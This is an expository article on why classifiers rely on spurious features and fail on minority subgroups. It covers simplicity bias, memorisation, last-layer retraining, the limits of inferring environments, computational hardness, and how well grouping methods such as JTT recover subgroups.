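Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the attribute a, also +1 or −1, agree with the label in 95% of cases. The classifier receives two normally distributed features, each with variance 1. The spurious feature s has mean 2a, and the core feature c has mean y. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses these means as a rough model of Waterbirds. Because its two possible means are farther apart, s predicts the attribute more accurately than c predicts the label.

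A linear rule computes the score w_s·s + w_c·c and predicts +1 if the score is positive. Given the label and attribute, s and c are independent, so the score is also normal, with standard deviation √(w_s² + w_c²). For an example with label +1, the score's mean is 2w_s + w_c if the attribute agrees with the label and −2w_s + w_c if it doesn't. The accuracy in a subgroup is Φ(mean / standard deviation), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. By symmetry, the accuracies are the same for examples with label −1.

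Take the rule that weights the features 2 to 1. Its standard deviation is √5 ≈ 2.24.

- In the majority subgroups the mean is 2×2 + 1 = 5, and Φ(5/√5) = Φ(2.24) ≈ 98.7%.
- In the minority subgroups the mean is −2×2 + 1 = −3, and Φ(−3/√5) = Φ(−1.34) ≈ 9.0%.
- The average is 0.95 × 98.7% + 0.05 × 9.0% ≈ 94.2%.

A rule that uses only the core feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in every subgroup, so its accuracy is Φ(1) ≈ 84.1% everywhere. The table compares this rule with two others, with accuracies in per cent.

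| Weights (spurious : core) | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 97.7 | 2.3 | 93.0 |
| 2 : 1 | 98.7 | 9.0 | 94.2 |
| 1 : 1 | 98.3 | 24.0 | 94.6 |
| 0 : 1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

Minimising average error therefore favours the 2:1 rule over the core-only rule by ten points, even though the 2:1 rule is 75 points less accurate in the minority subgroups. The 2:1 weights are the best possible for the majority subgroups alone. Equal weights do slightly better on average and are almost exactly what minimising squared error would give, but they still misclassify three quarters of the minority examples. If the correlation were weaker, with the attribute agreeing with the label less than about 84% of the time, the core-only rule would have higher average accuracy than the 2:1 rule.

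Garg and colleagues prove that no linear rule beats the core-only rule on the worst subgroup, because any weight on the spurious feature, positive or negative, helps one pair of subgroups and hurts the other. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a more general formula for the representations inside a network. In the usual case, worst-group error is Φ(S/2 − C/2). S is the distance between the average representations of two attribute values within a class, multiplied by the alignment of the classifier's weights with the direction between those averages. C is the same product for two classes with the attribute held fixed. For the 2:1 rule, the distances are 4 and 2 and the alignments are 0.89 and 0.45, so the error is Φ(1.79 − 0.45) ≈ 91%, which matches the 9% accuracy above.

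More data would not help, because these accuracies already assume unlimited training examples. But this explanation holds only if the core feature is noisy, which is a fair description of Colored MNIST but a poor one of Waterbirds. In Waterbirds, a classifier that ignored the background would in principle lose no accuracy on average, so reliance on the background needs another explanation.

### Easy features come first

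Neural networks tend to fit easy features before harder ones, and sometimes instead of them, a tendency called simplicity bias. A standard test uses images built like dominoes. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half shows one of two things that are harder to tell apart: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that when both halves predict the label perfectly in training, networks rely entirely on the easier top half. Average training error doesn't explain this reliance, because using either half would bring it to zero.

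Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, repeated the experiment with a ResNet-20 and treated the top digit as the spurious attribute. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, accuracy was 0% on test images whose halves disagreed. When it matched in only 99% or 95% of training images, while the bottom half still always matched, the networks learned the bottom half well. They did better still when a black rectangle replaced the top digit. So even 1% of counterexamples can make a large difference. But 5% of counterexamples in Waterbirds still leave ERM with a large gap, so simplicity bias can't be the whole explanation either.

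### Memorised exceptions

Counterexamples, where the spurious attribute points to the wrong label, should push a network towards the core feature, because a network that relies on the attribute misclassifies them. Memorisation weakens that push, because a network that has fitted each counterexample individually has no training error left to correct.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolated this effect in a simulation. The core feature fully predicted the label, while the spurious attribute agreed with the label 90% of the time. They scaled up the spurious feature by a factor of five so that training would learn it sooner. ERM fitted the spurious feature first. Once it had classified the majority correctly, only the minority examples still produced much loss, and the decision boundary moved until it depended on the core feature. The trained model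 did well on new examples from both groups.

They then gave every example its own random noise, unrelated to the label or the attribute. Training error again reached zero, but this time the model identified the minority examples by their noise. Its decision boundary stayed where it was, and it failed on new minority examples. Bayat and colleagues also prove a version of this for linear models with very large training sets. Without the noise, the model ends up using the core feature alone. With enough noise dimensions and a strong enough spurious feature, its prediction matches the attribute for almost every new example. Real photographs are also full of incidental detail, such as patterns of leaves, so the noisy case is closer to Waterbirds, where ERM fits nearly all of its training images.

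Experiments on real images give similar results. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes with a loss that gave every subgroup the same total weight. This removes the advantage that the two-feature model gains by doing worse on the minority. On CelebA, they varied the width of a ResNet-10 from 1 to 96. The narrowest network could not fit its training data, and its worst-group error was 12.4% in training and 25.6% on the test set. Wider networks reached zero training error, but their worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained a simple classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of a pretrained network's features. Worst-group test error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 combinations, and was at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit every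 training image. On both datasets, average error fell as the models grew.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large networks tend towards the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. In the two-feature model, this favours the spurious attribute, because a network that used the 2:1 rule would have to memorise the 5.8% of training examples that the rule gets wrong, while one that used only the core feature would have to memorise 15.9%. Their simulations support this account. With 3,000 training points, 90% of them in the majority and a core feature much noisier than the spurious one, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. The disadvantage of large models disappeared when the subgroups were equal in size or when noise replaced the spurious feature.

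The account also predicts that removing majority examples should work better than giving minority examples more weight, because removal makes the spurious solution harder to complete by memorisation. This prediction was correct. A large model trained on a balanced subset of less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it. But the failure does not require memorisation. Small networks also did badly without the extra weight on minority subgroups, as expected from the two-feature model.

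You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for where a network memorises minority examples. They zeroed up to three channels of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, choosing those with the largest weights or gradients. Training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 points in the minority subgroups and by at most 2.15 points in the majority ones. They conclude that a handful of channels memorise the minority examples. The evidence is weaker than this contrast suggests, because the network had not memorised much. Before the intervention, its training accuracy was 47.8% on landbirds on water and 69.6% on waterbirds on land. The largest change was also only 22 of the 184 training images of landbirds on water. Accuracy on the minority subgroups may be easier to disturb because more of their images lie close to the decision boundary.

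### Attributes that the network learns slowly

If networks rely on a spurious attribute because they learn it first, they should rely less on one that takes longer to learn. On SpuCoSun, ERM had a higher worst-group accuracy with the slower attribute, but only by about seven points. Joshi and colleagues note that the network still learned the slower attribute before the core feature, the type of scene. The comparison therefore shows the effect of a shorter gap between learning the two, but gives little evidence about attributes that a network learns after the core feature.

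With the slower attribute, the network already relied partly on core features early in training. This made its early predictions a less reliable indicator of which object an image contained, so JTT and SPARE did worse.

### Is the core feature missing or underweighted?

A network that labels birds by their background may not have learned what waterbirds look like, or it may represent the bird's shape but give it too little weight in the last layer. Fixing the first problem requires retraining the whole network, but retraining only the last layer can fix the second.

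Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird type and background. They tested each network on ordinary images and on images of the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
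| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background recognised isolated birds almost as well as a network trained only on isolated birds. It had evidently learned the features needed to recognise birds, but the background outweighed them in its predictions.

However, removing an attribute can itself mislead a network. In the domino images, a blank top half looks more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a new linear classifier on the network's representations, using images in which the two halves were unrelated. For the 7/9 and coat/dress images, this classifier reached high worst-group accuracy even when the original network had scored 0%. It failed for cars and trucks when the digit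 had matched the label in every training image. Apparently, a network can fail to represent the core feature when that feature is sufficiently harder to learn than the spurious one and the training data contain no counterexamples.

### Last-layer retraining

Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), turns this test into a remedy. It works as follows.

1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the training data, without subgroup labels.
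2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Collect a small set of examples in which all subgroups are equally common. For most of the benchmarks, Kirichenko and colleagues kept every validation example from the smallest subgroup and drew equally many from each of the others.
4. Train a new last layer on this set by logistic regression, with an ℓ1 penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They repeated this with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

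The only setting to tune is the strength of the penalty, which was chosen using half of the validation set before retraining on all of it. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, and its attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic group. The results below are in per cent.

| Benchmark | Worst-group, ERM | Worst-group, DFR | Average, ERM | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
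| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

These worst-group scores are close to those of group DRO, which needs a subgroup label for every training example. Average accuracy falls, as the two-feature model predicts for a rule that stops using a useful but unreliable feature.

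The same pattern appears in a network trained on ordinary photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to the original images of ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes. This model classified 92% of objects correctly on a black background, but only 86% when the same objects appeared on random backgrounds, so it could recognise some objects that it got wrong in front of a misleading scene. Part of the gap may arise because objects are harder to pick out of any busy scene. But refitting the last layer on images with random backgrounds improved accuracy on both tests, so much of the reliance on backgrounds must lie in the last layer's weights.

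Reliance on texture was harder to correct. On images where shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin, the ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

### What later work has confirmed and qualified

The main claim has held up well on the standard benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a follow-up in which Izmailov and colleagues (2022) found that features learned with ERM were highly competitive with those learned by specialised methods such as group DRO. Newer methods build on this result. *HSFM* (2026), for example, freezes the earlier layers and adjusts only the representations and the last layer, on the grounds that the decision rule is often what fails.

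The Waterbirds networks may have learned some of their core features for bird shape before ERM on Waterbirds, because they started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds. Pretraining can't be the full explanation, because the domino networks gave similar results without it. Garg and colleagues tested a method that splits examples by whether an earlier stage classified them correctly. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 42.3% when they froze the pretrained network and trained only the new classification layers, against 88.0% when they also trained the rest of the network. They had no balanced set to train on, so the result doesn't contradict DFR, but it suggests that the representation can also be part of the problem.

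DFR also does worse on harder data. It reached 67.3% and 68.2% on the two versions of SpuCoSun in the tests by Joshi and colleagues, compared with 90.6% on Waterbirds. Methods that retrained the whole network with full subgroup labels scored 64% to 70%, so DFR's low scores don't show that retraining only the last layer was the problem. Perhaps none of the methods learned the core feature well enough.

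LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, which they called a "free lunch". *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that the balance of the subgroups explained the results much better than the use of fresh examples. Retraining did not improve on ERM when the held-out data had the same balance as the training data, but it helped a great deal when the balance was better. Fresh examples might have mattered if the network's representations of its training images shrank towards a single point per class, dominated by the majority, while held-out images remained spread out. The paper found no such collapse within the usual length of training on four benchmarks.

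This also explains why some methods seem to work without subgroup labels. One gives each class the same share of the held-out data. In CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of the training images, but they would make up about 3% if half of all the images showed blond people. Another method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), gives more weight to held-out examples whose correct label the ERM model considered unlikely. Hill and colleagues attribute the gains of both methods mainly to this implicit balancing of subgroups. AFR can therefore replace subgroup labels only to the extent that the ERM model's mistakes are concentrated in the minority subgroups. If the mistakes come from blurred images or wrong labels, AFR will give those examples the extra weight instead.

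## Can the training data alone show which attribute is spurious?

Twenty training examples can be divided into two non-empty groups in 524,287 ways. Each example can go into either group, which gives 2^20 assignments. Half of these repeat the other half with the group names swapped, and one of the rest leaves a group empty, so the count is 2^19 − 1. For the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, the count has 1,444 digits.

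An algorithm that searches for hidden subgroups needs a criterion besides low accuracy for choosing among these partitions. Any imperfect classifier fails the group made up of all the examples it gets wrong, as Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, and those examples may have nothing else in common.

Stability is a more promising criterion. The strength of a spurious correlation often differs between environments, such as hospitals or years, while the relation between the core features and the label stays the same. An algorithm that could infer each example's environment could then identify the unstable attribute. But Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) showed in *ZIN* that inputs and labels alone don't contain enough information to do this.

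### One dataset with two explanations

Their example has a binary label and two binary features, which in Colored MNIST would be a digit's shape and colour. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of the data and colour in 85%. Half of the data come from each of two environments, but nobody recorded which examples came from which. Two different processes could have produced these data.

- **Shape is stable.** Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments. Colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, which averages 85%.
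- **Colour is stable.** Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments. Shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other, which averages 75%.

Within each environment, whether shape agrees with the label is independent of whether colour does, so the joint probabilities are products. Pooling the environments preserves the products, because only one of the two rates changes between them. Both processes therefore give the same four probabilities:

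- both features agree with the label: 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375
- only shape agrees: 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125
- only colour agrees: 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125
- neither agrees: 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375

A dataset of 800 examples in exactly these proportions makes the ambiguity concrete. The table splits it into two halves in two ways.

| Examples | Both agree | Only shape | Only colour | Neither | Shape agrees | Colour agrees |
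|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 800 | 510 | 90 | 170 | 30 | 75% | 85% |
| Split A, one half | 240 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 75% | 80% |
| Split A, other half | 270 | 30 | 90 | 10 | 75% | 90% |
| Split B, one half | 272 | 48 | 68 | 12 | 80% | 85% |
| Split B, other half | 238 | 42 | 102 | 18 | 70% | 85% |

Colour looks spurious under split A, and shape looks spurious under split B. The same 800 examples are consistent with both splits, and having 800 million would not change that. Only a record of where each example came from could show which split is real.

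### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues prove that the problem holds beyond this numerical example. They assume that the core features and random noise produce the label, and that the input contains enough information to recover both the core and the spurious features. Under these assumptions, there is always another process that generates exactly the same pooled inputs and labels but has at least one spurious feature among the causes of the label, so an algorithm that sees only those data can't tell the two processes apart.

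The proof uses the fact that one can sample the variables of a joint distribution in any order. One can draw a digit's colour first, then its label conditional on the colour, and then its shape conditional on both. The results have the same distribution as data from a process that started with the shape.

The theorem is general because it allows any such process, however implausible. For Waterbirds, the alternative is that the background determines the label, with some noise, and the label then determines the bird's shape. Anyone who knows that the labels are names of birds can rule this out, but that knowledge comes from outside the training data.

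The ambiguity is also smaller when the core feature is very reliable. If a feature agrees with the label in all of the pooled data, it also agrees in every subset, so no split can make it look unstable. But a perfectly reliable feature may still be spurious. In the domino images, both halves predicted the label perfectly in training, so no split could have made either half look spurious.

### Colored MNIST and its twin

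Lin and colleagues then tested several training methods on image versions of the two processes, Colored MNIST and a twin dataset called MCOLOR. In MCOLOR, colour is the true signal and shape is the spurious feature. Shape agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the test data.

One of the methods, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which also introduced Colored MNIST. Given the environments, IRM looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

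The other methods were trained without environment labels. EIIL infers the environments from an ERM model, and LfF ("learning from failure") gives extra weight to examples that a biased first model gets wrong. The table shows each method's accuracy in per cent and, for comparison, that of a model trained on the stable feature alone.

| Method | Knows the environments | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
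|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature only | no | 75.2 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| ERM | no | 86.4 | 14.5 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
| LfF | no | 76.7 | 21.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | no | 72.5 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 71.4 | 66.4 | 84.9 | 84.7 |

EIIL came close to the best possible result on Colored MNIST but failed on its twin, MCOLOR, where it still relied on shape. ERM relied on colour on both datasets, which happened to be the right choice on MCOLOR. Only IRM did well on both.

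ERM, LfF and EIIL each had nearly the same training accuracy on the two datasets, differing by at most 1.5 points. This is expected, because the pooled training data have the same distribution. Only IRM behaved differently on the two datasets, because only IRM had information that distinguished them. EIIL's 67.2% on Colored MNIST therefore shows that its guess about which feature is spurious was right for that dataset, not that it can discover the spurious feature.

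### Assumptions that can replace the missing information

Lin and colleagues conclude that methods without environment labels succeed through assumptions, and that researchers should state those assumptions. EIIL and LfF, like JTT, assume that a first model relies heavily on the spurious attribute. Simplicity bias makes this plausible when the attribute is easy to learn, but the assumption fails when the core feature is easier to learn or predicts the label better, as colour does in MCOLOR.

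*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) tries to state such assumptions exactly for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds, in which a core part determines the label and another part is spurious. One assumption, variation sufficiency, is that the relation between a spurious part and the label differs between at least two training environments, while the relation between the core part and the label stays the same. The other, variation consistency, is that whichever part correlates more strongly with the label in one training environment does so in all of them.

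The variation consistency assumption rules out some ambiguous cases. Suppose the core part agrees with the label 80% of the time in both environments, while the spurious part agrees 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. In the pooled data, each part agrees 80% of the time, and swapping them changes nothing. The assumption excludes this case because the spurious part is stronger than the core part in one environment and weaker in the other.

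Variation consistency alone does not resolve the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, although Chen and colleagues write that it does. Colour is the stronger predictor in both environments whether shape is stable (80% and 90% for colour, 75% for shape) or colour is stable (85% for colour, 80% and 70% for shape). Both processes satisfy both assumptions, and their pooled data are still identical.

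Any method that tells the core and spurious parts apart must therefore use information or assumptions beyond the training data. Chen and colleagues' method, GALA, trains an assistant model and compares the graphs that model classifies correctly with those it gets wrong. The theorem for GALA assumes that the spurious parts of these two sets are unrelated once the label is fixed, and that the size of the core part is known.

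GALA was more accurate than ERM in tests. When the core part had a correlation strength of 0.8 and the spurious part 0.9, GALA's accuracy was 76.4% and ERM's was 51.4%. When the spurious part's strength was only 0.7, GALA scored 83.7% and ERM 75.7%. But no two of the four synthetic datasets had the same pair of strengths swapped between the core and spurious parts, so the experiments didn't include the test that EIIL failed.

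On eight further datasets, GALA scored 73.6 on average and ERM scored 65.8. Most of this difference came from a graph version of Colored MNIST, where GALA scored 68.9 and ERM scored 21.6. On the other seven, which involve drug molecules and sentence sentiment, the average gain was only 2.2 points.

### Time, place and other side information

Developers can also use information that is neither part of the input nor the label, such as the time or place at which someone collected each example. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses this side information, which they call Z, to infer environments. One part of the algorithm divides the examples by Z so that separate classifiers, one for each environment, would beat a shared classifier by as much as possible. The other part trains the representation and the shared classifier to keep both the ordinary loss and this advantage small:

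min_{Φ, ω} max_{ρ, ω_1…ω_K} R(Φ, ω) + λ Σ_k [R_k(Φ, ω) − R_k(Φ, ω_k)]

Here Φ is the representation, ω the shared classifier and ω_k the separate classifier for environment k. The rule ρ assigns examples to K environments using Z alone. R is the loss over all the data, R_k is the part from environment k, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the representation includes colour, and colour becomes less reliable over time, classifiers trained on separate periods will have a lower loss than the shared one. The penalty then rises, and training removes colour from the representation.

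ZIN can identify the core features if Z meets two conditions:

- Given the core features, Z adds no information about the label. In symbols, H(Y | core, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | core) for every rule ρ, where H is the uncertainty that remains about the label Y.
- For every spurious feature s, some division by Z changes how s relates to the label, so that H(Y | s) − H(Y | s, ρ(Z)) is greater than zero by a fixed margin.

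Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient and, for ZIN, also necessary. They also assume, among other things, that every feature contributes some information about the label that the others lack. The proof covers selecting features from a given list and extends to linear mixtures of features. No such guarantee exists for neural networks in general.

The conditions also explain why the algorithm can't use the training inputs and labels themselves as Z. If the rule for assigning examples to environments used the labels, it could put all examples with one label into one environment and the rest into the other. The environment would then reveal the label, and even the core features would seem unstable.

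A simulation shows what happens when a condition fails. Each example had a position on a map, and the strength of the spurious correlation changed along only one of the two coordinates. The core feature agreed with the label 80% of the time at every position. The table gives the accuracy in the worst of four test environments.

| Side information | Worst accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 77.3 |
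| The relevant coordinate | 77.2 |
| The irrelevant coordinate | 16.8 |
| The input | 26.0 |
| The input and the label | 58.9 |

With the irrelevant coordinate, ZIN did no better than ERM, which scored 16.6%.

The evidence from real data is encouraging but less clear. One experiment trained models to detect smiles in CelebA, using a training set in which most women smiled and most men didn't. ERM had a worst test accuracy of 47.6%. ZIN had no gender labels but could use other annotations, such as "young" or "eyeglasses". Its worst accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM, which had environments based on gender. One of the seven annotations was "high cheekbones". Annotators may well be more likely to tick this when a person is smiling, in which case the annotation would carry information about the label and violate the first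 condition.

In another experiment, models learned to recognise types of land cover from satellite data collected outside Africa and were then tested in Africa. ZIN scored 66.1% with latitude and longitude and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues say the score was lower with climate because climate itself helps to predict land cover. EIIL scored 64.8% without side information, so its assumption about the first model may have been roughly correct here.

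Chen and colleagues object that side information is often unavailable or expensive, and that nobody can verify the conditions without making further assumptions. This is a serious limitation, because testing whether Z adds anything to the core features requires knowing the core features. A developer has to judge from knowledge of how the data arose. For chest X-rays, the hospital may look suitable as Z because hospitals may differ in how often they drain a pneumothorax, but it violates the condition that Z add nothing to the core features if pneumothorax is also more common at one hospital and its signs in the image are ambiguous. Knowing the hospital then helps to predict the diagnosis even for someone who has seen those signs.

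### When the environments are known

Without environments, side information or further assumptions, no amount of computation can distinguish the two processes in the counterexample. Knowing the environments can make the problem solvable in principle. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives conditions under which the set of core features is identifiable. The prediction rule must differ between environments if a core feature is left out or a spurious one is added, and spurious features must not be able to compensate exactly for a missing core feature.

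Even then, a particular method may fail. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes a predictor that has only a small IRM penalty and matches the best stable predictor on nearly all the training data. But if the test environment is far enough from the training environments, it matches the ERM solution on most test examples. IRM's good results on Colored MNIST and its twin therefore don't guarantee that it will work on other data.

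Finding the core features may also take too much computing time. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies linear prediction in two environments, assuming that all correlations within each environment are known exactly, as if there were unlimited data. The task is to decide whether any set of features has the same nonzero best linear predictor in both environments. Checking one set takes only two regressions, but 20 features form 1,048,575 non-empty sets, and each additional feature roughly doubles that number.

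Gu and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists think, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The problem remains NP-hard even when the data identify the stable predictor uniquely, so the difficulty doesn't come from many equally good answers. By contrast, finding the most accurate linear predictor for the pooled data takes only routine arithmetic.

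NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases may be easier. Gu and colleagues also propose a method that examines only a limited number of feature combinations. It recovers the stable predictor efficiently if the relations among the variables are simple enough in structure.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, reach a similar conclusion for a finite number of examples. They construct datasets with many features, in which a single combination of a few features predicts the label in a stable way. An exhaustive search can find this combination from a moderate number of examples, but any polynomial-time algorithm that came close to it would also solve a problem they assume to be hard, recovering a sparse signal from noisy data. The construction needs only two environments.

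The result of Zhou and colleagues depends on that assumption. They motivate the assumption with the planted clique problem, which involves finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network, but they don't claim that it follows from known results about that problem. The theorem of Gu and colleagues is firmer because it assumes only P ≠ NP. Zhou and colleagues also describe their hardness result as worst-case and list structures that make recovery efficient, such as core and spurious features that are uncorrelated within each environment. They suggest that Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST are among the easier cases, because each has a simple spurious signal that changes strongly.

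In their simulations with 20 features, four of them core, the best polynomial-time method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. Exhaustive search was still practical because there are only 4,845 ways to choose four features out of 20.

### Diversity between environments

Zhou and colleagues also measure how much the environments differ. Their parameter γ reflects how far the average value of a spurious feature, given the core features, varies from one environment to another. In one of their models, the environments differ only in how strongly the label affects the spurious features. If that strength is the same in all of them, γ is zero and no amount of data can identify the core features. Otherwise, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

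k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

where d is the number of dimensions in the input, k is the number of core dimensions and |E| is the number of environments. Halving γ therefore quadruples the number of examples needed. Doubling the number of environments without increasing γ halves the number needed from each one, so the total stays the same.

This formula requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction. Suppose two hospitals differ in how often they drain a pneumothorax, but both tend to X-ray their sickest patients lying down. Comparing them could show that drains are spurious, but it could not show that the patient's position is spurious too. Zhou and colleagues' general condition for identifying every spurious direction requires more environments than spurious dimensions, although fewer can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

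In the synthetic data, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features correctly selected from 20% to 100%. Choosing four of the 20 features at random would also give 20% on average. Using 2,000 examples instead of 200 increased the share from 70% to 100%.

The experiments on standard benchmarks are weaker evidence. For Waterbirds and CelebA, "low diversity" meant a strong spurious correlation in all environments, while "high diversity" meant removing this shared correlation. IRM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74% to 86%. ERM doesn't use environments, yet its accuracy rose from 68% to 84%, so much of the improvement probably came from the weaker correlation itself.

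### Checking a large family of subgroups

A more modest goal is to check only whether a finished classifier treats some subgroup differently from the rest. Kearns and colleagues studied this problem, which they call auditing, for subgroups defined by recorded attributes such as race and gender. They give the example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, it accepts half the people of each gender and half the people of each race. Checking race and gender separately would therefore miss that the classifier rejects every black woman.

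Checking combinations of attributes solves this problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose there are 20 two-valued attributes, and a group's definition can fix each one at either value or leave it open. That gives about 3.5 billion groups. The amount of data needed to estimate the rates for all of them grows much more slowly, roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, so the main obstacle is computing time.

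Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance whenever a chosen family of rules contains one that beats chance by a given margin. For example, suppose a classifier accepts half of all applicants but 80% of a subgroup that makes up a fifth of the population. It then accepts 42.5% of everyone else. Guessing "accepted" for the subgroup and "rejected" for everyone else correctly predicts 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 57.5% = 62% of the classifier's decisions, compared with 50% by chance. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance identifies a group with an unusual acceptance rate.

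Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for simple families, such as combinations of two-valued attributes or groups defined by a threshold on a weighted sum. Under standard assumptions, therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can audit these families for every data distribution. The same limit applies to audits of false positive rates (error rates among examples whose true label is negative), so it affects the search for subgroups with many errors.

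As with the other hardness results, typical cases may be much easier. Developers routinely train classifiers on problems that are hard in the worst case, and the equivalence means that they can use the same heuristics for auditing. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary linear regression to audit classifiers on a dataset about communities and crime, with groups defined by thresholds on 18 attributes, and found violations produced by standard training. But a heuristic may find nothing even when the family contains a failing subgroup.

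When the attribute is hidden, the auditor must also decide which groups to consider, such as groups defined by a network's representation of each image. More computing time allows a more thorough search of these groups, but it can't reveal a subgroup that none of them even roughly matches.

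## How accurately do grouping algorithms recover the subgroups?

Training data alone can't show which attribute is spurious, so every algorithm that infers subgroups from them needs an assumption. Most assume that a model trained with ERM has learned the spurious attribute, and that its mistakes, its representations or the image regions it relies on will separate the majority from the minority. Developers usually test such an algorithm by training a new classifier on the inferred subgroups and reporting its worst-group accuracy. This test is indirect because a classifier can improve even when many examples are in the wrong subgroup. Only a few papers compare the inferred subgroups with the true ones.

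### Mistakes on the training data

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses the simplest signal, the mistakes of a first model.

1. Train a first model with ERM for a few epochs, or passes through the training data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set.
3. Train a second model on all the data, counting each example in the error set λ times.

Training of the first model has to stop early, because a fully trained network would leave the error set almost empty. Garg and colleagues tuned JTT on two datasets and chose a single epoch for the first model and a λ of 20 or 50.

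Bayes' rule shows how much of the error set belongs to the minority. Suppose there are two classes and the attribute agrees with the label in a share ρ of the examples. The first model predicts whatever the attribute suggests, except in a share ε of cases, spread evenly over the subgroups. It then misclassifies a majority example only when it departs from the attribute, with probability ε. It misclassifies a minority example whenever it follows the attribute, with probability 1 − ε. Therefore

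P(minority | error) = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

In a set of 1,000 examples with 95% agreement between attribute and label, 950 are in the majority and 50 in the minority. If the model departs from the attribute 2% of the time, it misclassifies 49 minority examples and 19 majority ones, so the minority makes up 72% of the errors. If it departs 10% of the time, it misclassifies 45 minority examples and 95 majority ones, and the minority's share falls to 32%. In general, the minority makes up more than half of the errors only if ε is smaller than 1 − ρ, which means the model's predictions must match the attribute more often than the labels do. A stronger spurious correlation makes this condition harder to meet.

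An impure error set can still be useful for training. With λ = 50, the minority's share of the total weight in this example rises from 5% to 57% when ε is 2%, and to 29% when ε is 10%. But in the second case, most members of the error set are not in the hidden subgroup, so the set is a poor estimate of the subgroup itself.

Assuming that the first model's departures from the attribute are spread evenly is a simplification. A first model that has partly learned the core feature will depart from the attribute mostly on minority examples, where the core feature and the attribute conflict. The error set will then contain fewer minority examples, but also fewer majority examples, than it would if the departures were spread evenly.

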